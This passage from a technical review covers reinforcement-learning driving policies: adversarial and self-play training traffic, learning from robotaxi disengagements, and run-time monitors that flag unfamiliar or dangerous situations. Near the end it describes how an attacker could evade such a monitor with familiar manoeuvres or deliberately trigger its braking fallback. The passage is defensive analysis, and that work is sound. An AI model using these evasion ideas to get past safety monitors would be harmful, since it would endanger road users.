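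CounterPlay's lead over continued self-play was largest in log replay (10.0 points) and among IDM cars (8.8). It was smallest among the cautious learned drivers (5.7), which use the starting policy's network. The lead was therefore larger in less familiar traffic, which is encouraging for transfer to drivers outside the training set.

Most of the improvement came from finishing trips in the 23.1% of interactive tests where the original policy had timed out. CounterPlay completed 45.9% of these tests, while continued self-play completed only 4.9%. CounterPlay's completion rate gained about 10.6 percentage points from these tests and lost about 3.4 from failures in tests that the original policy had passed.

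In the normal driving style, CounterPlay reduced at-fault collisions from 3.75% to 2.57%, but continued self-play reduced them further, to 2.17%. In a style halfway between normal and aggressive, CounterPlay had the lower rate, at 1.79% compared with 2.75% for continued self-play. Setting the original policy to drive aggressively also raised its score, to 69.85, but increased its at-fault collision rate to 4.38%. CounterPlay balances progress and safety better than this change does, though its benefit for safety alone depends on the policy's driving style.

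### Making training scenes more dangerous

*Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Ou and colleagues, August 2026) describes a second network that edits the training scenes. This network receives the positions and speeds in a scene and the driving policy's internal representation of the scene, so its edits can depend on what the current policy handles poorly. It ranks the other road users by importance and selects eight. It can then change their speeds and when they appear, as well as the ego vehicle's starting state.

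To find out whether a change was useful, the simulator runs the original and the edited scene with the same policy and the same random seed. At each step it calculates a threat level between 0 and 1 from the time to a possible collision, the distances to other road users and the road edge, and whether the car has crashed or left the road. The threat score for a whole run is

ξ = C · (1 + βV) / (1 + β)

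where C is the average threat over the most dangerous steps, V is the average change in threat from one step to the next, and β sets how much V matters. A sudden danger thus scores higher than a steady one of the same severity. The editing network learns to make changes that raise ξ, and the simulator stores the most threatening scenes for later training. Their share of the training scenes grows over time.

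The policy was trained on about 4 million simulated kilometres and tested on NAVSIM v2, whose second stage uses harder, synthetic scenes. In that stage it avoided at-fault collisions in 96.7% of cases, compared with 94.5% for the best earlier system. It stayed within the drivable area slightly less often than that system, at 93.7% compared with 94.2%.

These figures do not show how much the choice of scenes contributed. The paper compares the full method with plain PPO, random changes and a version without information about the policy. All 18 figures for those three alternatives are identical to the figures it lists elsewhere for NavFormer, RAP and ZTRS, three unrelated driving systems. Separate experiments are unlikely to produce identical results, so at least one of the tables is probably wrong. The learning curves are better evidence, but only for the comparison with plain PPO. The full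 method reached a given level of collision avoidance after about half as much driving as plain PPO.

The threat score also does not distinguish avoidable from unavoidable danger. The same problem arises with vehicles trained to cause crashes.

### Learning from real disengagements

A disengagement, when the human supervisor of an automated car takes over, can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to simulate. But one recording is very little to learn from, and the supervisor may have taken over for no particular reason. In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse 2,843 robotaxi disengagements in Beijing and Guangzhou and propose a way to deal with both problems.

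Their method searches for the moment when another road user began to behave unlike those in the policy's training. A prediction network trained on the same traffic as the policy generates 1,000 possible positions for each road user one second ahead. If the actual position has a probability below 0.01% under the distribution fitted to these predictions, the method marks the behaviour as out-of-distribution. It presumes that the earliest such behaviour caused the disengagement, and discards the recording if there is none.

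The simulator then rebuilds the scene around that moment. In some training episodes, the road user repeats the recorded behaviour, such as running across the road. In others, a standard driver or pedestrian model takes control just as the unusual behaviour would have begun, so the pedestrian may stop. Because training includes both kinds of episode, the policy can't do well just by stopping for every pedestrian.

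The researchers reconstructed 100 cases of a pedestrian or cyclist rushing across the road and 100 cases of an overtaking car cutting in sharply. They trained a policy on no more than 5% of each set and tested it on all 200 cases. They compared it with two other policies, one trained directly on the replayed recordings and one trained with the unusual behaviour starting at a random moment.

| Case and training | Collided | Got stuck | Passed |
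|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing pedestrian or cyclist, replay only | 45% | 0% | 55% |
| Rushing pedestrian or cyclist, random moment | 12% | 39% | 49% |
| Rushing pedestrian or cyclist, DRARL | 0% | 18% | 82% |
| Sharp cut-in, replay only | 42% | 0% | 58% |
| Sharp cut-in, random moment | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| Sharp cut-in, DRARL | 6% | 13% | 81% |

This is a large reduction in collisions from a handful of examples, and it concerns the sort of behaviour that causes trained policies to fail. However, DRARL got stuck in 18% and 13% of cases, while the policy that trained on replays never did. Starting the reconstruction at the moment of the takeover brought almost no improvement, because by then the policy had already made its mistake.

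The detector correctly found no cause in 92.5% of 2,400 moments of normal driving, and in 99.7% when Zhou and colleagues ignored road users more than 20 metres away. The researchers tested a policy they had trained in CARLA rather than the robotaxis' own software, so the disengagements supplied realistic behaviour but were not failures of that policy.

### What the extra variety costs

More varied training can make a policy worse at ordinary driving, a loss that Marvi and colleagues call the "diversity tax". When they added Gigaflow's random reward weights to their plain self-play policy, its score on Waymo fell from 99.29% to 94.70% and its collision rate rose from 1.92% to 4.60%, even though they set the weights to normal values for the test. On nuPlan, the score fell from 97.97% to 91.82%. They argue that it is hard for one network to represent several incompatible aims.

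Gigaflow drove very well with randomised weights, so the loss in performance may depend on the scale of training. Gigaflow learned from over a trillion transitions, while Marvi and colleagues trained for 1.5 billion steps, varied only three weights and copied none of Gigaflow's other features. Developers with small budgets therefore cannot assume that randomisation will work for them as it did at Apple.

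More training would not remove every cost. Suppose that merging in front of another car gains the ego vehicle 0.1 if the other driver makes room, and ends in a crash with a penalty of 1 if not. If a share q of drivers refuse to make room and look just like the rest, the average value of merging is

0.1 × (1 − q) − 1 × q = 0.1 − 1.1q

Waiting is worth 0, so the best policy merges only if q is below about 9%. If 1% of real drivers refuse but the simulator makes 20% of them do so, the policy will learn never to merge. It will avoid all of these crashes but give up an average of 0.089 each time it could have merged in real traffic. The policy is overcautious on real roads because it learned the best behaviour for the simulated traffic.

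If instead 5% of the simulated drivers refuse, the policy will still merge, and will crash whenever it meets one of them. Adding unusual drivers to the training traffic therefore doesn't ensure that the policy guards against them. Another option is for the developer to raise the crash penalty. At a penalty of 10, merging is no longer worthwhile once q exceeds 1%.

The conflict is milder when the policy can tell cooperative drivers from uncooperative ones in time. A car that has not slowed at all after two seconds is less likely to make room, and a policy that has practised with uncooperative drivers can learn to wait to see whether a car slows. Gigaflow's erratic drivers give no such warning before they act, so the policy can protect itself against them only by leaving more room around everyone.

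Experiments show the same trade-off. Wei and colleagues trained one version of their policy to copy its own cautious style. It had fewer at-fault collisions than CounterPlay in the normal style (1.86% against 2.57%) but a lower score (61.18 against 66.61), so a ranking based only on collisions would have put it first.

### Unrealistic partners and missing behaviour

The probing cars behave in varied ways but do not necessarily drive like people, because nothing in their bonus rewards human-like driving. Marvi and colleagues note that even their neutral cars may ignore lane-keeping and right-of-way rules, because the reward leaves these out. Training with such cars may still teach a useful skill, such as braking for a car in the wrong place, but it can also use up training time on situations that never occur.

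Randomly varied drivers can also all share the same odd habit. The Tartu drivers ranged from reckless to very careful, but they all used one network, and the finished policy still gave way on the main road in most of the junction scenes. Varying how strongly a driver avoids crashes does not change the rule it has learned for who goes first. Chang and colleagues anchor self-play to human data to address this problem.

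Every generator also has limits that its designer may not notice. No car in Gigaflow can brake harder than 5 m/s² or drive faster than 30 m/s, whatever its reward weights. In the earlier braking example, a 10-metre gap was enough at 5 m/s² but not at 6. Gigaflow's training could not have taught its policy to allow for harder braking, although the policy may keep a longer gap than that anyway. The Tartu drivers could not exceed about 4.4 m/s².

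The targeted methods are more limited in the behaviour they can produce. The scene editor changes speeds and starting times, so it can make a car arrive at a worse moment but does not add new manoeuvres. CounterPlay chooses among five driving styles that its designers picked by hand. Probing cars can combine acceleration and steering freely within the simulator's limits, but they stop searching for failures wherever the policy is confidently wrong.

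Real disengagements can provide examples of behaviour that no designer imagined, but only after it has happened. Zhou and colleagues cite an average of 47,000 kilometres per disengagement for automated vehicles in the United States. At that rate, a fleet would need to drive 4.7 million kilometres to collect 100 disengagements of any kind, and far more to collect 100 of one rare kind.

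## Recognising unfamiliar situations while driving

Even very varied training leaves out some behaviour, so a car may first meet that behaviour on the road. A monitor that detected unfamiliar situations could slow the car before the policy made a mistake. An ordinary policy gives no such warning, because it outputs an action for any input, familiar or not. A policy trained with PPO does output probabilities, but these determine how often it chooses each action and don't estimate how likely the action is to be safe.

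### Ten networks and a threshold

In their 2020 truck experiment, Hoel and colleagues obtained a warning signal by training ten networks and measuring how much their estimates differed. Network k estimates the return of action a in state s as

Qₖ(s, a) = fₖ(s, a) + β · pₖ(s, a)

Both f and p are neural networks that start with random weights. Training adjusts f but not p, which the researchers call the prior. They set the constant β, which determines how much the prior contributes, to 50.

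Suppose an action in a familiar state is worth 80, and the prior adds 6 to one network's estimate and subtracts 4 from another's. Training moves the first network's f towards 74 and the second's towards 84, so both totals approach 80. In a state unlike any in training, neither f has learned to offset its prior, so the totals will probably differ.

The networks also learn from different data. A randomly chosen network drives each training episode, and each step has a 50% chance of being added to each network's own store of experiences. Training all ten took 72 hours, twice as long as training a single DQN.

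Once training is over, the truck runs all ten networks at every step and calculates a ratio for each action:

c = standard deviation of the ten values / mean of the ten values

In ordinary test traffic, the ratio for the chosen action settled at around 0.01, so Hoel and colleagues set the threshold at 0.02. The truck takes the action with the highest mean value among those whose ratio is below the threshold. If no action qualifies, it falls back to staying in its lane and braking at 4 m/s².

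The following example uses invented values and only five networks to keep the arithmetic short.

| Action | Five estimates | Mean | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change lane | 70, 78, 84, 90, 98 | 84 | 9.6 | 0.115 |
| Keep speed | 78, 79, 82, 85, 86 | 82 | 3.2 | 0.039 |
| Slow gently | 75, 76, 76, 76, 77 | 76 | 0.6 | 0.008 |

An ordinary policy using these means would change lane. Under the threshold rule, the truck slows gently because only that action has a ratio below 0.02. If the five estimates for slowing were 72, 74, 76, 78 and 80, their mean would still be 76, but the ratio would be 0.037. No action would then be below the threshold, so the truck would brake hard.

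### The stopped car and the speeding car

In ordinary test traffic, both the single DQN and the ten networks learned to complete every episode without a collision, although the DQN occasionally collided later in training. Hoel and colleagues then tested both in two scenes, with the stopped car and the speeding car described earlier, whose speeds were outside the training range of 15 to 35 m/s.

In the first, the truck drove at 25 m/s towards a stopped car 300 metres ahead, and slower vehicles in the next lane kept it from moving over. The DQN hit the car. The ten networks' mean values at first favoured keeping the same speed, which would also have led to a collision. But the ratio rose above the threshold as soon as the stopped car came within the truck's 200-metre sensor range, and the truck braked hard. It needed about 78 metres to stop from that speed, much less than the distance to the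 car.

In the second scene, the truck had reason to overtake a slow vehicle ahead just as the speeding car approached from behind in the neighbouring lane. The DQN pulled out and caused a collision. The ten networks also gave lane changes the highest mean values, but with ratios above 0.025. Staying in lane and slowing at 1 m/s² had a ratio of about 0.015, so the truck did that instead, without needing the fallback action, and overtook after the speeding car had passed.

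The margin in the second scene was small. With a threshold of 0.03 instead of 0.02, the lane change might have passed the test. Scenes with an oncoming vehicle were much easier to recognise, with ratios above 0.2. These staged scenes show that the method can work, but they don't measure the collision rate in unfamiliar traffic.

### Faster cars at an intersection

*Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* tested the same method over many episodes. The ego vehicle approached a crossing at 10 m/s and met one to four other cars. Three quarters of these cars drove through regardless of what the ego vehicle did. In training, the other cars had desired speeds of 8 to 12 m/s. The ratio for the chosen action averaged about 0.04 and stayed below 0.15 in 99% of cases, so the researchers set the threshold at 0.2. The fallback action was to give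 way, braking at up to 10 m/s².

They then set all the other cars to the same fixed speed and raised it in stages from 10 to 20 m/s. The paper plots the collision rates without giving figures, but it describes the effect of the threshold.

| Other cars' speed | Without the threshold | With the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 8–12 m/s, as in training | Occasional collisions | No collisions |
| Fixed speeds of 10–20 m/s | Collisions, including one example at 20 m/s | Almost all collisions avoided |

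The faster the other cars drove, the more often the ego vehicle used the fallback action. In the example at 20 m/s, the networks' values favoured crossing ahead of the other car, which would have been possible at the speeds used in training. The ratio exceeded the threshold for every action just before the last point at which the ego vehicle could still stop.

The method also helped in familiar traffic, because some dangerous situations were rare there. The networks were seldom trained on those situations, so their priors still made their estimates differ. In one such situation, the ratio rose sharply while the ego vehicle was making the mistakes that led to a collision.

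Stronger braking may account for part of the improvement. The policy's ordinary actions were limited to 5 m/s², half the fallback's limit, and could change acceleration only gradually. From 10 m/s, a car needs 10 metres to stop at 5 m/s² and 5 metres at 10 m/s². The study did not test a policy that had no uncertainty threshold but could brake at 10 m/s².

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, returned to the problem with a truck that had to cross dense traffic at an intersection where obstacles hid some of the cars. They compared the spread of the estimates directly with a threshold instead of first dividing it by the mean. That ratio can become very large when the mean is close to zero, even if the estimates barely differ. They also added a separate threshold for aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance and which more training would not remove, such as uncertainty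 about whether a hidden car is about to appear.

| Thresholds used, in familiar traffic | Collisions | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| Aleatoric only | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| Aleatoric and epistemic | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

The aleatoric threshold caused most of the delay. Using the epistemic threshold as well removed the remaining collisions and added less than two seconds on average.

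The group then raised the other cars' maximum speed from 15 to 25 m/s. Without an epistemic threshold, collisions increased significantly. A strict threshold cut collisions to almost zero, but more episodes timed out because the truck had not crossed within 100 seconds. The group had programmed the other cars to ignore the truck, so the test was harsher than most real crossings.

### Predicting danger instead of unfamiliarity

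An unfamiliar situation may be harmless. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) trained a DQN to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Under many of the new settings, the movements differed greatly from those in training, but the pole stayed up. Most of the highly uncertain cases in the self-play tests by Marvi and colleagues also ended without a failure.

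Deciding what counts as unfamiliar is also difficult. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines one kind of shift as a difference between how probable a transition is on the road and how probable it was during development. A car cannot measure that difference from one event. If the car ahead brakes very hard once, that may be a rare event that also occurred in training or the first sign that traffic has changed.

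Lin and colleagues built a monitor that predicts whether the ego vehicle will come too close to another car. They trained a PPO policy, which controlled only the steering, on a two-lane race track with one other car, then tested it with up to five. The monitor uses the last five steps to predict all the cars' positions over the next five, then finds the ego vehicle's smallest predicted distance to another car. It raises an alarm if that distance is less than the 5.4-metre safety limit plus an allowance for prediction errors.

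The allowance adapts as the car drives. The monitor recalculates a number δ after each step, and a lower δ means a larger allowance:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + 0.005 × (0.1 − eₜ)

Here e is 1 if the latest checkable prediction was too optimistic by more than the allowance, and 0 otherwise. Each such error lowers δ by 0.0045 and every other checked prediction raises it by 0.0005, so the changes balance when one checked prediction in ten is an error.

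The table shows results with five other cars. Recall is the share of dangerous approaches that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct. The monitor could give at most five steps of warning.

| Monitor | Recall | Precision | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction without an allowance | 82% | 71% | 4.16 steps |
| Fixed allowance | 90% | 67% | 4.52 steps |
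| Adaptive allowance | 97% | 54% | 4.88 steps |
| Adaptive allowance, retrained predictor | 98% | 59% | 4.93 steps |

The adaptive allowance detected nearly all the dangerous approaches, but almost half of its alarms were false. Retraining the predictor on recordings of situations it had predicted badly recovered some of the lost precision. The retrained predictor had already been exposed to the busier traffic, so the third row better represents performance in unfamiliar traffic.

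The method's mathematical guarantee holds however traffic changes, but it covers only an average over time. With these settings, the share of predictions that are too optimistic is at most 10% plus 21/T after T steps, which allows 31% after 100 steps and 11.4% after 1,500. The errors could all occur in the few moments when a collision is near. The monitor received the exact positions of the other cars, and the study measured its alarms without giving the car any way to respond to them.

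### Run-time monitors in 2026

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) lists other ways researchers monitor driving systems. Some monitors check a planned path against the predicted movements of other road users, some check for unusual inputs, and others examine a network's internal activity. The paper's own method checks whether a system's planned path matches the system's written description of the manoeuvre.

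Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, trained a small monitor to read a driving system's internal representations of other road users, the car's plan and the road map. The monitor learned from recorded failures which patterns tended to appear within the two seconds before a collision, a red-light or stop-sign violation, or a departure from the route. In October 2026, the researchers tested it on three systems trained on recorded driving, not by reinforcement learning. They set each alarm threshold so that no more than 5% of ordinary moments triggered an alarm.

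| Driving system | Failures with a warning | Average warning time, counting misses as zero |
|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 49.7% | 0.70 s |
| UniAD | 72.5% | 1.12 s |
| VAD | 71.3% | 1.23 s |

These thresholds favour the monitor because the group chose them on the same routes it used to measure the results. With a threshold chosen beforehand on other routes, the monitor warned of only 43.7% of DriveTransformer's failures. A simpler check for abrupt changes in the car's plan caught 60.1%, with slightly fewer false alarms. On 220 new routes, again with thresholds chosen beforehand, the monitor warned of 69% to 72% of failures across the three systems.

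Unlike the ten-network method, this monitor needs examples of failures to learn from. It added less than 3% to the driving systems' computing time, while the ten-network method runs ten networks for every decision.

### Confident errors

A monitor based on disagreement between networks misses a danger if they all make the same mistake. When Hoel and colleagues used too few networks or gave the priors too little weight in the 2021 intersection experiment, the spread was too small to identify dangerous situations reliably. The number of networks and the weight of the priors had little effect on driving in familiar traffic, so an ordinary driving test would not reveal that the monitor was weak. If the priors have too much weight, it is hard to train the other networks to compensate for them.

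Adding more networks can't help if the observation omits the information that determines whether an action is safe. If the policy receives only positions and speeds, all ten networks may estimate that it is safe to merge in front of a distracted driver, and their estimates may not diverge until that driver fails to slow down.

A car can also be in danger in a familiar situation, such as the 10-metre gap in the earlier braking example. The networks would have trained extensively on that gap and would probably give similar estimates of its value, so the ratio would stay low until the leader braked hard.

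### False alarms

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms, because most moments of driving are ordinary. If 5% of ordinary moments trigger an alarm, the alarm is on for about three minutes in every hour of normal driving. Suppose a failure is imminent in 1 of 10,000 moments, and the monitor flags half of those moments and 5% of the rest. It then flags about 1,000 harmless moments for each dangerous one it catches.

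Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues accepted an even higher rate in *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. They trained a PPO policy to drive on a simulated highway and recorded its network's internal activity at 500 moments of normal driving. Their detector raised an alarm when later activity differed too much from these recordings. Most of the eleven detection methods they tried almost perfectly separated normal driving from strong attacks on the sensor data.

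For their crash tests, they set one of the best detectors to flag 10% of normal samples. Episodes lasted up to 40 decisions. If false alarms were independent, 98.5% of normal episodes of that length would contain at least one, though in practice false alarms would probably cluster, which would lower this figure. The group ended each episode at the first alarm, as if the car had stopped safely in an emergency lane, and reported far fewer crashes. Some of that reduction could come from false alarms that ended episodes before a crash could happen.

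*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) addresses how false alarms build up over repeated checks. A barrier certificate is a function that scores how safe a state is. For the car to stay safe, this score should change in a certain way from one step to the next. The monitor accumulates evidence that this condition has failed. If the condition holds, the probability of any false alarm during an episode stays below a chosen limit, however long the episode lasts. This doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect a real danger in time.

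### Late warnings and dangerous braking

The stopped-car experiment succeeded largely because the truck could detect the car from 200 metres away. If a bend had hidden the car until it was 60 metres ahead, the same fallback action, braking at 4 m/s² from 25 m/s, would have left the truck hitting the car at about 12 m/s (43 km/h). The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) argues that a monitor has to intervene before the safety margin runs out, allowing for delays in sensing, computing and braking.

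The warnings that Liang and colleagues measured would often come too late for a car to stop completely. When their monitor did warn of a DriveTransformer failure, the warning came about 1.4 seconds ahead on average. A car travelling at 25 m/s that started braking at 6 m/s² half a second after the warning would slow only to about 19.5 m/s by the time of the failure. Braking would make a crash less severe but might not prevent it.

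Some systems spend part of the available time deciding how to respond. In a test set-up described in *AutoAgent0* (2026), the monitor raises an alarm when the scores of the driving system's best candidate paths are too close together or too evenly spread. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, then chooses whether the car should continue driving normally or stop. The model is allowed up to one second to respond, during which a car travelling at 25 m/s covers 25 metres. Using a second model could prevent unnecessary stops, but the car has to remain safe while it waits.

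Hard braking can cause a crash, so braking in response to a false alarm adds risk for no benefit. Suppose the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² from 25 m/s with a lorry 20 metres behind it at the same speed. If the lorry's driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and can brake no harder than the ego vehicle, the lorry hits it at a relative speed of 6 m/s. Avoiding the collision would have required a gap of 37.5 metres.

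Braking whenever the policy is uncertain can also be dangerous, because the truck could stop in the middle of an intersection, in the path of crossing cars. In the 2021 experiment, Hoel and colleagues therefore let the truck stop only if it could do so before the intersection. Otherwise it followed the policy's recommendation, even though the monitor had classed it as uncertain. The researchers suggest that a real vehicle would need a more advanced backup, such as a separate method for planning a safe stop.

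*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from highway simulations with deliberately faulty commands. A good outcome depended on both detecting the problem early and having an effective fallback. A developer therefore has to test the monitor and the fallback together, in traffic that includes vehicles behind the car, and count unnecessary stops as well as collisions.

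### Why an alarm does not reveal the cause

An alarm does not show whether another driver intended to cause a crash. The ten-network method calculates its ratio from positions, speeds and possible actions, so identical braking produces the same ratio whatever the driver's reason.

The detector that Pintor and colleagues built has the same limitation, although they designed it to detect attacks. It learned only from normal driving, so it measures how far the network's activity departs from its activity during that driving. Tampered sensor data can produce a large departure, but so might a faulty sensor or a driver behaving very unusually. The group tested only sensor attacks but suggests that the method could also help against adversarial policies, in which another vehicle causes the failure by how it drives.

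The absence of an alarm doesn't rule out an attack either, since an attacker may choose a familiar manoeuvre that keeps the ratio low. An attacker could also trigger the alarm on purpose, for example by driving past at an extreme speed, so that the fallback action makes the car brake hard or stop. This attack would succeed even though the monitor had correctly recognised an unfamiliar situation.

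A recording of the monitor's output can still help an investigator reconstruct a crash. It can show when the uncertainty rose and whether the policy or the fallback action was in control at impact.
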